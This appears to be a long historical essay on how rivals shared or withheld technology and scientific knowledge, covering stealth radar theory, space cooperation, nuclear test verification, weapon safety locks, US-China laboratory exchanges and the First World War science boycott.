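Denys Overholser, a radar specialist at Lockheed, found the translation in the mid-1970s and saw that engineers could use it to calculate an aircraft's radar echo before building it. According to Lockheed Martin's *Denys Overholser* (2026), this led to a computer program called ECHO 1. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, explains that the program calculated in only two dimensions, so the designers gave the aircraft flat facets. Air & Space Magazine's *Unconventional Weapon* says the design that took shape in the summer of 1975 had no curved surfaces. A demonstrator flew in 1977, and the public learned of the resulting F-117 only in 1988, according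 to Silicon Chip, an electronics magazine. Northrop engineers used the same theory for the B-2 bomber.

Overholser's manager, Ben Rich, called the book "the Rosetta Stone breakthrough for stealth technology" in his memoir (quoted in Greenspun, 2016, *History of Stealth Aircraft*). He gives the book's age as nine years, but it was about thirteen. *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is more cautious. It treats radar physics as one of two developments crucial to finding the right shape, and notes that shape mattered more than the radar-absorbing materials the United States already had. Lockheed also needed computers and money from DARPA. The Soviet Union had the theory thirteen years earlier but did not build such an aircraft.

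Soviet officials could have seen the risk, since the book's foreword mentions results "of interest for radar". They apparently allowed its publication because they saw no military use for it. Seeing one would have taken unusual foresight, because no computer in 1962 could apply the theory to a whole aircraft. The United States used this openly published Soviet result to build the F-117, which it kept secret for eleven years after the demonstrator flew.

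### What governments refused to share

The United States tightened its policy towards China just as Russia was selling to the Chinese. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite for INTELSAT crashed just after lift-off. American companies helped investigate the accident, and the US government later accused them of passing on rocket expertise without a licence. Congress responded by putting commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons from 1999, which effectively ended Chinese launches of satellites with American parts. American manufacturers lost business to European ones. One European manufacturer advertised satellites as free of restricted American components, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2005.

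The Wolf Amendment, which Congress added to NASA's budget in 2011, stops the agency from spending money on direct cooperation with China without specific approval. China has no equivalent law and has said it is willing to share its Moon samples, as the space governance researcher Art Cotterell points out in *Space isn't all about the "race"*, an essay on Space.com. Even before the amendment, no Chinese astronaut had been aboard the International Space Station. China built its own station and has kept crews on it almost continuously since 2021.

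The amendment has made it harder for American scientists to study Chinese samples. In December 2020 the Chinese probe Chang'e-5 brought back 1.7 kilograms of lunar soil and rock from a younger region than any Apollo crew had visited. An American geologist co-authored one of the first papers dating the rocks, in October 2021, but access to the samples took longer. In 2023 NASA had to assure Congress that researchers it funded could apply for them without breaching the law. In April 2025, a little over four years after the samples reached Earth, China announced loans to institutions in six countries, including Brown University and Stony Brook University in the United States. By comparison, NASA and the Soviet Academy exchanged Apollo and Luna 16 samples in 1971, about nine months after Luna 16 returned.

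### How long the spread took

The table gives the delay for each main case and the factor that did most to end it.

| Technology | First use | Wider use | Delay | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-American rescue satellites | 1982 | 1982 | none | mutual need, goodwill |
| Apollo 11 samples for foreign laboratories | 1969 | 1969 | under 1 year | law, goodwill |
| NASTRAN software | 1968 | 1971 | 3 years | law |
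| Communications satellites | 1962 | 1965 | 3 years | money, American policy |
| Weather pictures | 1960 | 1963 | under 4 years | goodwill, prestige |
| Chang'e-5 samples for American laboratories | 2020 | 2025 | over 4 years | goodwill, after a legal obstacle |
| GPS without deliberate errors | 1978 | 2000 | 22 years | American policy |
| Ufimtsev's theory in American aircraft design | 1962 | 1975 | 13 years | open publication |
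| RD-180's engine family in American rockets | 1985 | 2000 | 15 years | collapse, money |
| Hall thrusters on American satellites | 1971 | 1998 | 27 years | collapse, money |
| Corona photographs | 1960 | 1995 | 35 years | collapse |
| Free Landsat images | 1972 | 2008 | 36 years | American policy |
| Soyuz technology in Chinese crew flights | 1967 | 2003 | 36 years | collapse, money |

When the leading country wanted foreign users from the start, others got the technology within four years. The delay was longer when a government saw military value in the technology, and it rarely ended because of goodwill. Landsat was an exception, because its images were never secret but still reached most people later than Soviet rocket engines reached the United States. Congress wanted customers to pay for them.

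Russia chose its buyers and charged them, and China still needed eight years after the Soyuz deal to put a crew in orbit. The word "collapse" is therefore misleading for some of these cases if it suggests that knowledge simply leaked out.

### What the spending did for the American economy

Politicians often claim that the Moon programme paid for itself through new technology. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested part of this claim. *Moonshot* (2023), the working-paper version of their study, reports that NASA's share of federal spending rose from 0.9 per cent in 1961 to 4.4 per cent in 1966. In 1965 NASA's contractors employed 376,700 people.

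NASA needed results quickly and hired companies that were already good at the work. These companies might have grown anyway, so comparing places with and without NASA contracts would prove little. Kantor and Whalley therefore took their list of space technologies from declassified CIA reports on the Soviet space programme rather than from NASA. They compared the technical terms in these reports with the text of American patents from before 1958 to identify which industries in which counties had already been doing space-related research before the race began.

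They then compared growth between 1947 and 1992 in 86 urban counties and 19 industries:

effect = (A − B) − (C − D)

A is the change after 1958 in the space industries (electronics and transport equipment) in places with a strong record of relevant patents, and B is the change in the same industries elsewhere. C and D are the changes in all other industries in those two groups of places. If employment had grown by 60, 20, 15 and 10 per cent, for instance, the effect would be (60 − 20) − (15 − 10) = 35 percentage points. Subtracting B removes nationwide changes in the space industries, and subtracting C − D removes advantages that helped every industry in an inventive place. The two groups had grown at similar rates before 1958, which makes the comparison more believable.

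In the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), an interview with both economists, Kantor says the programme made the favoured industries grow by 35 to 50 per cent. But the benefits did not spread to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The contractors became bigger without becoming noticeably more productive. The effects had not grown much by the early 1990s, though they should have if other companies had needed time to learn the new technology.

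*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) estimates that each dollar of NASA spending raised local output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The working paper had put the figure at $1.60, so the estimate depends a good deal on the method. But both versions found little sign of technological spillovers, and the published article calls the programme's economic effects "only modest". Kantor's explanation is that NASA mostly combined existing ideas and sped up their development instead of producing new fundamental knowledge.

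The study covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out whatever farmers, airlines and shipping companies gained from satellites. It also leaves out NASA's own laboratories and its spending at universities, where more of the basic research took place, and any technology that spread abroad. Kantor and Whalley describe their estimate of spillovers as a lower bound. *Space exploration and economic growth* (Corrado, 2023) gives a more favourable picture of the early period, estimating that later space activity raised American output by about 0.9 per cent over 20 years and that the first decades had much larger effects. A national estimate can include gains that a comparison of counties misses, but those gains are harder to separate from the other causes of American growth in the 1960s.

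### Did it matter who won?

A good deal of evidence supports the view that the benefits of the space race reached everyone, so winning it mattered little. Anyone with a cheap receiver can use GPS, and countries that never launched a rocket get weather pictures and rescue services from satellites. The Moon landing itself had almost no effect on these benefits. Weather and communications satellites were working years before Apollo 11, and the Soviet Union could still build them after it lost the race to the Moon.

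But most countries received a service rather than the ability to provide it. Even with Russian help, China launched its first astronaut 42 years after Gagarin's flight. The openness was also partly due to the United States. Soviet law did not require the space programme to publish its work, and the programme did not admit until 1989 that it had tried to send cosmonauts to the Moon. The world might have got much less from satellites if the Soviet Union had led in them, though it may have made no difference which country put people on the Moon first.

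Other people read the same history as evidence that the leader gains first and sets the rules. INTELSAT is their best case, because the United States used its head start to get a majority of the votes and to keep Symphonie out of the market. GPS is another example, since the Pentagon decided for ten years how accurate everyone else's navigation could be. These advantages were real but temporary. Comsat lost its majority within nine years, and American pressure helped persuade Europe to build Ariane.

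The Soviet lead in rocket engines and Hall thrusters lasted longer than most American leads, but it gave Moscow no power over anyone. Few foreigners could buy the technology while the Soviet Union existed, and by the time they could, the sellers were desperate. A technical lead gave a country influence only if others wanted the technology and the country could offer it on its own terms.

The cases best support a more limited claim, that the knowledge spread only in part and governments held back what was militarily useful. Civilians got Landsat while the Corona photographs stayed secret, and INTELSAT's members learned to build ground stations but not rockets. But governments could hold back only what they recognised as useful and could afford to keep. Soviet authorities allowed Ufimtsev's book to be published because they did not see its military use. Russia sold the engines that later launched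 American spy satellites when it could no longer pay the people who made them.

These cases probably also understate how much military technology has stayed secret, because a technology that a government has kept secret since the 1960s would not appear in any table of delays.

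## When did rivals share knowledge about dangerous technology, and what leaked?

Governments usually withheld knowledge that had military value, but nuclear weapons gave them a reason to make exceptions. If a rival misread a test, lost control of a warhead or fired one by accident, its enemies would suffer too. American scientists therefore sometimes discussed subjects closely related to their core weapons work with Soviet and Chinese colleagues, and intelligence agencies followed these discussions closely.

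### The Pugwash meetings

In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others published a manifesto asking scientists to assess the dangers of nuclear war together. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. Seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. They discussed radioactive fallout, arms control and the responsibilities of scientists. The meetings continued and became the best-known track-two (unofficial) dialogue of the Cold War.

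Participants in the Pugwash meetings were supposed to speak only for themselves. The Soviet scientists, however, needed the Communist Party's permission to attend and reported back to it. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a study that treated the meetings largely as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. But the scientists' ties to the party also helped make the meetings useful, because an American who convinced a Soviet academician had reached someone the leadership listened to. The Americans had connections too. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attended the Moscow meeting at the end of 1960 and became President Kennedy's science adviser a few weeks later.

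### What the experts in Geneva could detect

In 1958 Eisenhower and Khrushchev agreed to let scientists study whether anyone could police a ban on nuclear tests. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, a few weeks before the conference at which fusion researchers disclosed their research.

Tests in the air leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away. Underground tests are much harder to identify, because seismometers also record earthquakes. To tell the two apart, the experts relied mainly on the direction the ground first moves. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so every station should record a push first. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so some stations record a push first and others a pull. When the signal is weak, background noise hides this first movement.

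The experts agreed that 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could police a ban on underground explosions down to about 5 kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tonnes of TNT. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look suspicious, so inspectors would have to visit the sites. Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty the day after the conference ended. By early November the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all stopped testing, and none resumed until 1961.

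The agreement among the scientists broke down within months. They had based their figures for underground explosions on a single American test of 1.7 kilotons. New American tests in October 1958 produced weaker signals than expected, and the US government announced in January that the proposed network would work only above about 20 kilotons. American physicists then calculated that a country could cheat by setting off an explosion in a large cavity, which would muffle it. A small American test in a salt cavern confirmed this in 1966, reducing the signal by a factor of about 70. But because the scientists had agreed on numbers so early and from so little data, the honest correction looked like bad faith, and Soviet delegates suspected the Americans of inventing excuses.

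The dispute greatly benefited earth science. Lloyd Berkner, who had suggested the International Geophysical Year, led a panel that urged the US government to pay for better seismology. The government then gave standard seismometers to about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Their records helped geologists show that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates.

### The test ban of 1963

Negotiators spent the next few years arguing about how many inspections the Soviet Union would accept. In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash meeting in London proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, which would reduce the need for foreign staff on Soviet soil. Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to Kennedy that December, offering three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

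The same letter shows how a private conversation between diplomats can go wrong. Khrushchev wrote that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, in October that two to four inspections a year would be enough. The United States wanted eight to ten, and later reduced this to seven. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept three and felt cheated.

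The two governments and Britain signed a treaty in Moscow on 5 August 1963 that avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. Each side could detect the other's tests in the air, in space and under water from outside its borders, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Nobody built the network designed in Geneva. Both superpowers moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

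Historians disagree about how much the scientists contributed to the treaty. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that they played a large role, because their contacts gave Soviet leaders proposals and arguments to use against the Soviet military. Marc Trachtenberg, in *A Constructed Peace* (1999), explains the treaty mainly as part of a settlement over Germany, in which West Germany accepted that it would not have nuclear weapons. Public alarm about fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis also pushed both leaders towards an agreement.

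The failed inspection talks support Trachtenberg's side. The scientists had put most of their effort into how to verify a ban on all tests, and the politicians chose a ban that did not need such verification. But the scientists had also established which kinds of test a government could detect from abroad, and without that knowledge the limited treaty would have been hard to defend in the US Senate. Andrei Sakharov later wrote that in 1962 he had urged the minister in charge of the Soviet bomb programme to revive the idea of a ban that left out underground tests. If his advice reached Khrushchev, it did so through the weapons programme and not through a foreign conference.

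### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviet Union of probably breaking this limit, and the dispute turned on rock. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield, the energy it releases, from its magnitude:

magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The numbers a and b depend on the place. The hot rock deep under Nevada, where the United States tested, absorbs much of the shaking, while the old, cold rock under the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan transmits more of it. Typical published values of a and b are 3.92 and 0.81 for Nevada and 4.45 and 0.75 for Semipalatinsk. A Soviet test at the legal limit of 150 kilotons would therefore have had a magnitude of about 6.1. Anyone who applied the Nevada values to that test would have estimated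 its yield at about 470 kilotons, roughly three times the limit. American officials did correct for the difference, but they disagreed about how large the correction should be.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, arranged the first on-site measurements. In May 1986 it signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismic stations near both countries' nuclear test sites. Yevgeny Velikhov, the physicist who had taken over the Soviet fusion programme after Artsimovich, signed for the Academy. By July, American university seismologists were recording at Karkaralinsk, and they soon had three stations within about 200 kilometres of the Soviet site.

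Gorbachev had stopped Soviet nuclear testing in August 1985 and wanted the United States to follow, so foreign instruments in Kazakhstan supported his case. The instruments revealed little secret information while there were no explosions to record. The visiting Americans measured background noise, earthquakes and the way waves travelled through the local rock. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during each test. That September, the Americans and their Soviet hosts set off chemical explosions of 10 and 20 tonnes to produce signals of known size for calibration.

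Because of this restriction, researchers could not use the stations to determine whether the Soviet Union had broken the limit. The stations did show that small explosions in the region produced clear signals, and that the Soviet government would let foreigners work near a site it had kept closed for nearly forty years. The access surprised Western governments more than the signals did, because Soviet officials had refused for decades to allow such stations.

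### Measuring each other's bombs

The Reagan administration did not think distant seismometers were accurate enough, so it wanted to measure Soviet tests from a few metres away. The two governments tried this in 1988 in a Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August with Soviet scientists present, and the Soviet Union exploded one near Semipalatinsk on 14 September with Americans present. They had agreed that each bomb should yield between 100 and 150 kilotons. They also exchanged the yields of earlier tests so that each could check its seismic formula for the other's site.

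The American method used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. Instruments at the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable, and each pulse bounced back from the end. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable from the bottom up, and the echoes came back sooner. The echoes therefore showed how fast the shock was travelling, which depends on the yield. For the first few thousandths of a second, the shock's distance from the bomb roughly follows

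R = k Y^0.175 t^0.475

where Y is the yield, t the time since the explosion and k a constant for the rock. Doubling the yield increases R by only 13 per cent. A small error in distance therefore becomes a much larger error in yield, so 10 centimetres in 10 metres, or 1 per cent, would put the yield wrong by about 6 per cent. The visitors needed to know precisely where the bomb was, and they could not find that out from outside the fence.

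Measuring so close to the bomb created an intelligence risk. An exploding bomb gives off a burst of radiation and electrical noise, and a cable that picked up this burst might reveal how the bomb was built. In June 1990, after the experiment, the two governments signed detailed rules to limit this risk. Visitors had to bring two identical sets of equipment, so that the host could choose one for the measurement and examine the other. The host could also fit devices that kept the cables from recording anything except the shock wave, and did not have to show visitors the bomb itself.

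These rules came too late to matter much for testing, because the Soviet Union held its last test in October 1990 and the United States held its last in September 1992. American and Soviet weapons scientists had got to know each other while working for weeks at each other's test sites, and some of them helped start the cooperation between laboratories that followed the Soviet collapse.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

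A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorised code. Members of Congress who toured bases in Europe in 1960 found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by very few American soldiers. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for nuclear weapons in Europe.

The United States also wanted Soviet nuclear weapons to have locks, since a rebellious Soviet officer could have started a war that neither government wanted. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that Moscow would hear about them. The Soviet Union developed its own code locks, but it is unclear how much the American hints contributed.

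McNaughton could share the idea without revealing a weapon's design, because any engineer who hears of an electrical switch that closes only with the right code can design one. The later American locks were harder to copy. They accept codes of up to 12 digits, disable the weapon after a few wrong attempts and sit so deep inside the warhead that a thief would have to wreck the warhead to bypass them. An engineer has to know how the warhead works to fit such a lock, so a foreign adviser would also learn a good deal about it.

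In 2024, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued that the way rivals can share a safety technology depends on its complexity, using American attempts to share nuclear safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. A country can share the idea behind a simple technology in public. Sharing a complex one requires close technical work, in which each side risks exposing secrets, so it also requires a high degree of trust. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, presents complexity and trust as the two main factors in Ding's account.

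The American work with Russia in the 1990s fits Ding's argument well. From 1994, specialists from the two countries' weapons laboratories worked together on storing and monitoring warheads and nuclear material, after years of personal contact and under security rules agreed in advance. But Ding's cases are few, and they differ in other ways. In the 1990s Russia was short of money and no longer regarded the United States as its main enemy, which may have mattered as much as trust between specialists. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, agrees with Ding that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. It also warns, citing the permissive action links, that help with safety can improve a rival's capabilities.

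### American and Chinese weapons scientists

China is the harder case for Ding's argument, because the scientists got on well and the exchange still failed. The exchange began at a banquet in Washington in January 1979, when Harold Agnew, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists had designed the first atomic bomb, told a visiting Chinese physicist that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that the visitor, Wang Ganchang, had led the experimental work on China's bomb. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and took part in much of what he describes, tells the story in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). He argues openly for cooperation, so his judgements of its benefits call for some caution.

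In 1982 Agnew, by then a private citizen, became the first Westerner to visit Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take rock samples home, and Los Alamos analysed the samples to learn how explosions there would register on seismometers. His hosts also asked for help with permissive action links. Agnew passed on the request, but the US Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

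Agnew thought the refusal was very short-sighted. The legal reason for it was weak, because the treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to get them, and it counts China, which first tested a bomb in 1964, as a nuclear power. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might have helped China with such locks.

Each side used the visits to study the other. Five Americans toured Lop Nur and other weapons sites in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists from Los Alamos, and the other three, as their hosts knew, worked on foreign intelligence analysis. In February 1994 a Chinese delegation that included a general toured the three American weapons laboratories. The delegation also asked to see the Nevada test site in return for the visit to Lop Nur, but the Department of Energy refused.

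Hecker led a group to the Chinese weapons academy in Mianyang that October. Yang Fujia, the university physicist who had arranged most of these contacts, had told him that he could deal with the academy directly as a scientist or go through a military commission as an official, with "no mixing". The hosts talked candidly, even about the Tiananmen Square protests, but did not mention that they were about to test a bomb at Lop Nur. The test took place on 7 October, during the visit. Hecker learned its purpose much later from a book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, who says the test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads.

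The Americans came away worried about Chinese warheads, which seemed to rely on careful handling rather than safe design. The weapons apparently lacked one-point safety, a design standard that prevents a significant nuclear explosion if the explosive around the nuclear core accidentally goes off at a single point. They also seemed to lack the less sensitive explosives that the United States used to prevent such accidents.

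The official programme did not address any of this. The State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited them to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to guarding and accounting for nuclear material. Officials from six American agencies supervised the work. Joint projects began in 1997, and the largest was a week-long demonstration of equipment for protecting nuclear material, held in Beijing in June 1998. Hecker had hoped to build enough trust to discuss warhead safety. By Ding's reasoning this was a sensible order, but the programme ended before it reached warhead safety, where China most needed help.

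Hecker thinks the Chinese visitors cared more about how American laboratories trained people and organised research than about particular weapons, though he does not claim that China learned nothing of military value. China later rebuilt its weapons academy as a modern research laboratory, apparently on the American model, and gave it a graduate school. Much of that model was described in open publications, and most of the rebuilding came after the exchanges had stopped. Still, an institution that can design better warheads is worth more to a rival than a single design, and security officers checking documents would not have detected the transfer of knowledge about how to build one.

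### The Cox Report

The exchanges ended because of a congressional investigation. In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out what China had gained by launching American satellites. In October it widened the inquiry to spying at the nuclear laboratories, according to *The Cox Committee Report*, a summary from CISAC, Stanford University's security studies centre. A censored version of the committee's report came out on 25 May 1999.

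The nuclear charges began with a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995. He brought evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, a compact American warhead for submarine missiles, and some information on six other American warheads. The Cox committee concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of that information in its next missiles. Members of both parties reached this conclusion unanimously, according to National Security Report's *Reforming the Department of Energy*, a House committee newsletter.

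The critics mostly accepted that spying had taken place but disputed how much it had achieved. In *The Cox Committee Report*, an assessment published at Stanford, Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) found that some important facts in the committee's report were wrong and some conclusions unwarranted. They said readers could not tell how much China had learned from spies and how much from open sources. The American Institute of Physics (1999) wrote that the report and the press had both tended to exaggerate China's nuclear capability. According to the Los Angeles Times' *House Report on Spying Leans Toward Dire Side*, two senior Energy Department officials gave a Senate committee starkly conflicting estimates of the damage, and the Cox committee relied heavily on the more alarming one. Nicholas Rostow, of Cox's office, wrote a reply to the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky's part of the Stanford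 assessment, which the Project on Defense Alternatives lists beside it.

A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reviewed the damage for the head of the CIA, found that China had obtained classified warhead information by spying and that this had probably sped up its later work. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones, and it saw no sign yet that China's deployed missiles used stolen data. It also advised the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they might improve safety. According to Hecker, Congress and the administration ignored this advice.

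The government suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, of spying. It dismissed him in March 1999, charged him with copying restricted files and kept him in solitary confinement. Prosecutors never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker, who defends the laboratory against the espionage allegation, still calls Lee's security violations egregious.

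Nobody has shown that the W-88 information leaked through the exchange programme. The informant appeared two years before the first joint projects, so those projects cannot have been the source, although the earlier visits might have been. Spies can also succeed without an exchange. Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet agents obtained secrets from the wartime American bomb project, when the two countries had no scientific exchange on nuclear weapons.

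China broke off contact with the American weapons laboratories after the report. Some cooperation on civilian nuclear security resumed in the following decade, and academics kept up unofficial meetings. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford's work with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, held an unofficial (track-two) dialogue outside Beijing in July 2026, when rivalry had derailed official talks on nuclear security (NTI, 2026).

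### When sharing is worth the risk

Panofsky's main complaint was about method. In Panofsky, in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*, he objected that the Cox committee had listed losses without weighing them against what the United States had gained. The comparison he wanted can be written as an inequality. A government should share a safety method if the harm it can expect to avoid, because its rival is safer, exceeds the harm it can expect from the capability the rival gains:

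a × (p₀ − p₁) × L > q × G

On the left, a is the chance that the rival adopts the method. The chance of a disastrous accident or unauthorised launch is p₀ without the method and p₁ with it, and L is the harm such an event would do to the country that shares. On the right, q is the chance that sharing gives the rival a military capability it would not have got anyway, and G is the expected harm from that capability.

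The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a lock would reduce the chance of a disaster over ten years from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, a disaster would cause 10,000 units of harm, and the rival has a 50 per cent chance of fitting the lock after hearing a public speech about it. The left side is 0.5 × 0.01 × 10,000, or 50. If the speech has a 10 per cent chance (q) of helping the rival's weapons programme, and that help would cause 200 units of harm, the right side is 0.1 × 200, or 20, so the government should share. It should stop sharing if q rises above 25 per cent.

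Suppose the lock is complex and the rival's engineers can fit it only with help inside the laboratory. Working this closely might raise q to 40 per cent and the right side to 80, which is more than the 50 on the left. But it also makes the lock more likely to be fitted and to work. If a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the left side becomes 90 and sharing is still narrowly worthwhile. Complexity increases both the risk and the benefit, so it isn't enough on its own to determine whether sharing is worthwhile.

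A government that trusts the locks on its weapons may keep more weapons armed and ready to fire, which would cancel some of the gain in safety. But the visitors also benefit by learning about the rival's programme. Hecker says the 1994 trip gave the Americans far more insight into China's weapons establishment than they had ever had.

The larger difficulty is that nobody can measure most of these quantities. Governments find out about thefts, sometimes years later, but they can't tell when a lock has prevented an accident. Officials who have to defend a decision in public will therefore tend to give more weight to the thefts.

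When the United States and China tried to revive their laboratory exchanges, Qian Shaojun, the general in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, asked for a letter from the US government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both countries. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear weapons agency, tried several times in 2005 and 2006 to get one. His colleagues in the Bush administration were prepared to say that the exchanges had been legal, but not that the United States had gained anything from them, and Qian never got his letter.

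## What happens to science when rivals stop exchanging it?

In subjects less secret than nuclear weapons, economists have tried to measure the value of exchange by comparing research before and after rivals stopped or resumed sharing it. The best-documented break began in 1914, when the First World War cut British, French and later American scientists off from their German colleagues.

### The manifesto and the boycott

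German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the First World War, so researchers elsewhere had much to lose from a break with them. In October 1914, 93 German intellectuals signed a manifesto defending the German army's conduct in Belgium, where it had killed civilians and burned the university library at Leuven. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) counts 14 Nobel laureates in science among the signatories. The British chemist and Nobel laureate William Ramsay attacked them in *Nature* and was already proposing postwar restrictions on German scientists, while chemists on both sides went to work on poison gas.

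Just before the war ended, Allied scientists announced that they would not resume personal relations with their enemies until the "concert of civilized nations" had readmitted Germany and its allies. They founded an International Research Council whose statutes excluded those countries. Even conference organisers outside the Council generally followed its policy. They shut German scientists out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those in 1924 and 1925. Seventy German mathematicians attended the International Congress in Cambridge in 1912, but the organisers of the next two, in Strasbourg and Toronto, invited no Germans.

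Scientists organised this boycott themselves, whereas those De Beer described had kept in touch despite their governments. In 1922 the Council's Allied majority rejected a proposal from neutral countries to let the Germans in. The Council ended the boycott only in June 1926, six months after the Allied governments signed the Locarno treaties with Germany. The German academies then declined its invitation to join.

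### Eddington and the eclipse

Admirers of scientific internationalism prefer to remember Arthur Eddington, a Cambridge astronomer and Quaker who opposed the boycott. Albert Einstein had completed his general theory of relativity in Berlin in 1915. British scientists could not get German journals normally, but Willem de Sitter, an astronomer in the neutral Netherlands, explained the theory to Eddington in 1916. It predicts that starlight passing the edge of the Sun bends by an angle of

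δ = 4GM/(c²R)

where G is the gravitational constant, M and R are the Sun's mass and radius, and c is the speed of light. This comes to 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Newton's theory gives half as much if light consists of particles that gravity attracts.

Astronomers in 1919 could photograph stars close to the Sun only during a total eclipse, and they compared the stars' positions with those in photographs taken at night. On 29 May 1919 Eddington observed an eclipse from Príncipe, an island off West Africa, while another British team observed it from Sobral in Brazil. Eddington's plates gave a deflection of starlight of 1.61 arcseconds, and the better Sobral telescope gave 1.98. The other Sobral telescope gave 0.93, close to Newton's value, but the astronomers discounted it because its focus had shifted. Critics later accused them of favouring Einstein, although a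 remeasurement of the plates in 1979 supported their decision.

The result made Einstein famous in Britain but did not end the hostility. The Royal Astronomical Society's council voted to give him its gold medal for 1920, but the members refused to confirm it. He received the medal in 1926, the year the boycott ended. The organisers of the Solvay conferences, small meetings of leading physicists in Brussels, invited no German but Einstein in 1921 and 1924. He was an easy exception because he was a Swiss citizen and had not signed the manifesto. He refused the second invitation because they had left out his German colleagues.

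The expeditions involved little cooperation, since Einstein took no part in them. British astronomers tested a theory already in print, and they needed only one Dutch colleague to pass it on. Most research depended on a steadier supply of results from the other side.

### What the break cost

Iaria and his colleagues traced that supply through the date stamps Harvard's librarians put on each journal when it arrived. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard before the war, about 500 days in 1917, and about 100 days in the early 1920s. The delay for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27, then partly recovered.

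Iaria and colleagues tested whether scientists used less of the enemy's research by looking at the references in some 35,000 papers from 1905 to 1930. They counted only references to work from the previous five years. An American paper that cites two American papers, one British and one German, for example, has a home share of 0.5, an allied share of 0.25 and an enemy share of 0.25. After 1914 the enemy share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85 per cent.

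That percentage is easy to misread because a reference that moves from a German paper to an American one widens the gap between the home and enemy shares twice, by lowering the enemy share and raising the home share. Since the three shares add up to one, the published estimates imply that the enemy share fell from about 26 per cent before the war to an average of about 14 per cent afterwards, with a low of about 7 per cent around 1919. Even so, scientists cited their enemies' new work roughly half as often as before the war.

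The drop seems to have happened because authors had not seen the newer German papers, rather than because they refused to cite them as a political gesture. They went on citing German papers from before the war as much as ever. Authors in neutral countries did not cite less foreign work during these years.

To find out whether this reduced anyone's output, Iaria and his colleagues compared scientists who had relied on enemy research to different degrees. They defined frontier work as the 1 per cent of papers in each field that later scientists have cited most. For each field in each country, they measured how much of the frontier work cited between 1905 and 1913 came from home, from allies and from the enemy. American biochemists had taken 32 per cent of their frontier references from the enemy side, mainly Germany, while American biologists had taken only 6 per cent. They then measured how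 the output of such groups changed after 1914, using much the same method as Kantor and Whalley's study of NASA spending.

The full analysis covers 8,734 university scientists in many fields and countries. After 1914, American biochemists published about a third fewer papers a year than they would have if their output had changed as the biologists' did. Italian physicists, who had relied very heavily on German work, lost an estimated 55 per cent of their output compared with a field that drew its frontier work only from home. The gap had not closed by 1930, four years after the boycott ended. Losing access to the top 1 per cent of papers did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 per cent, and the most productive scientists lost the most.

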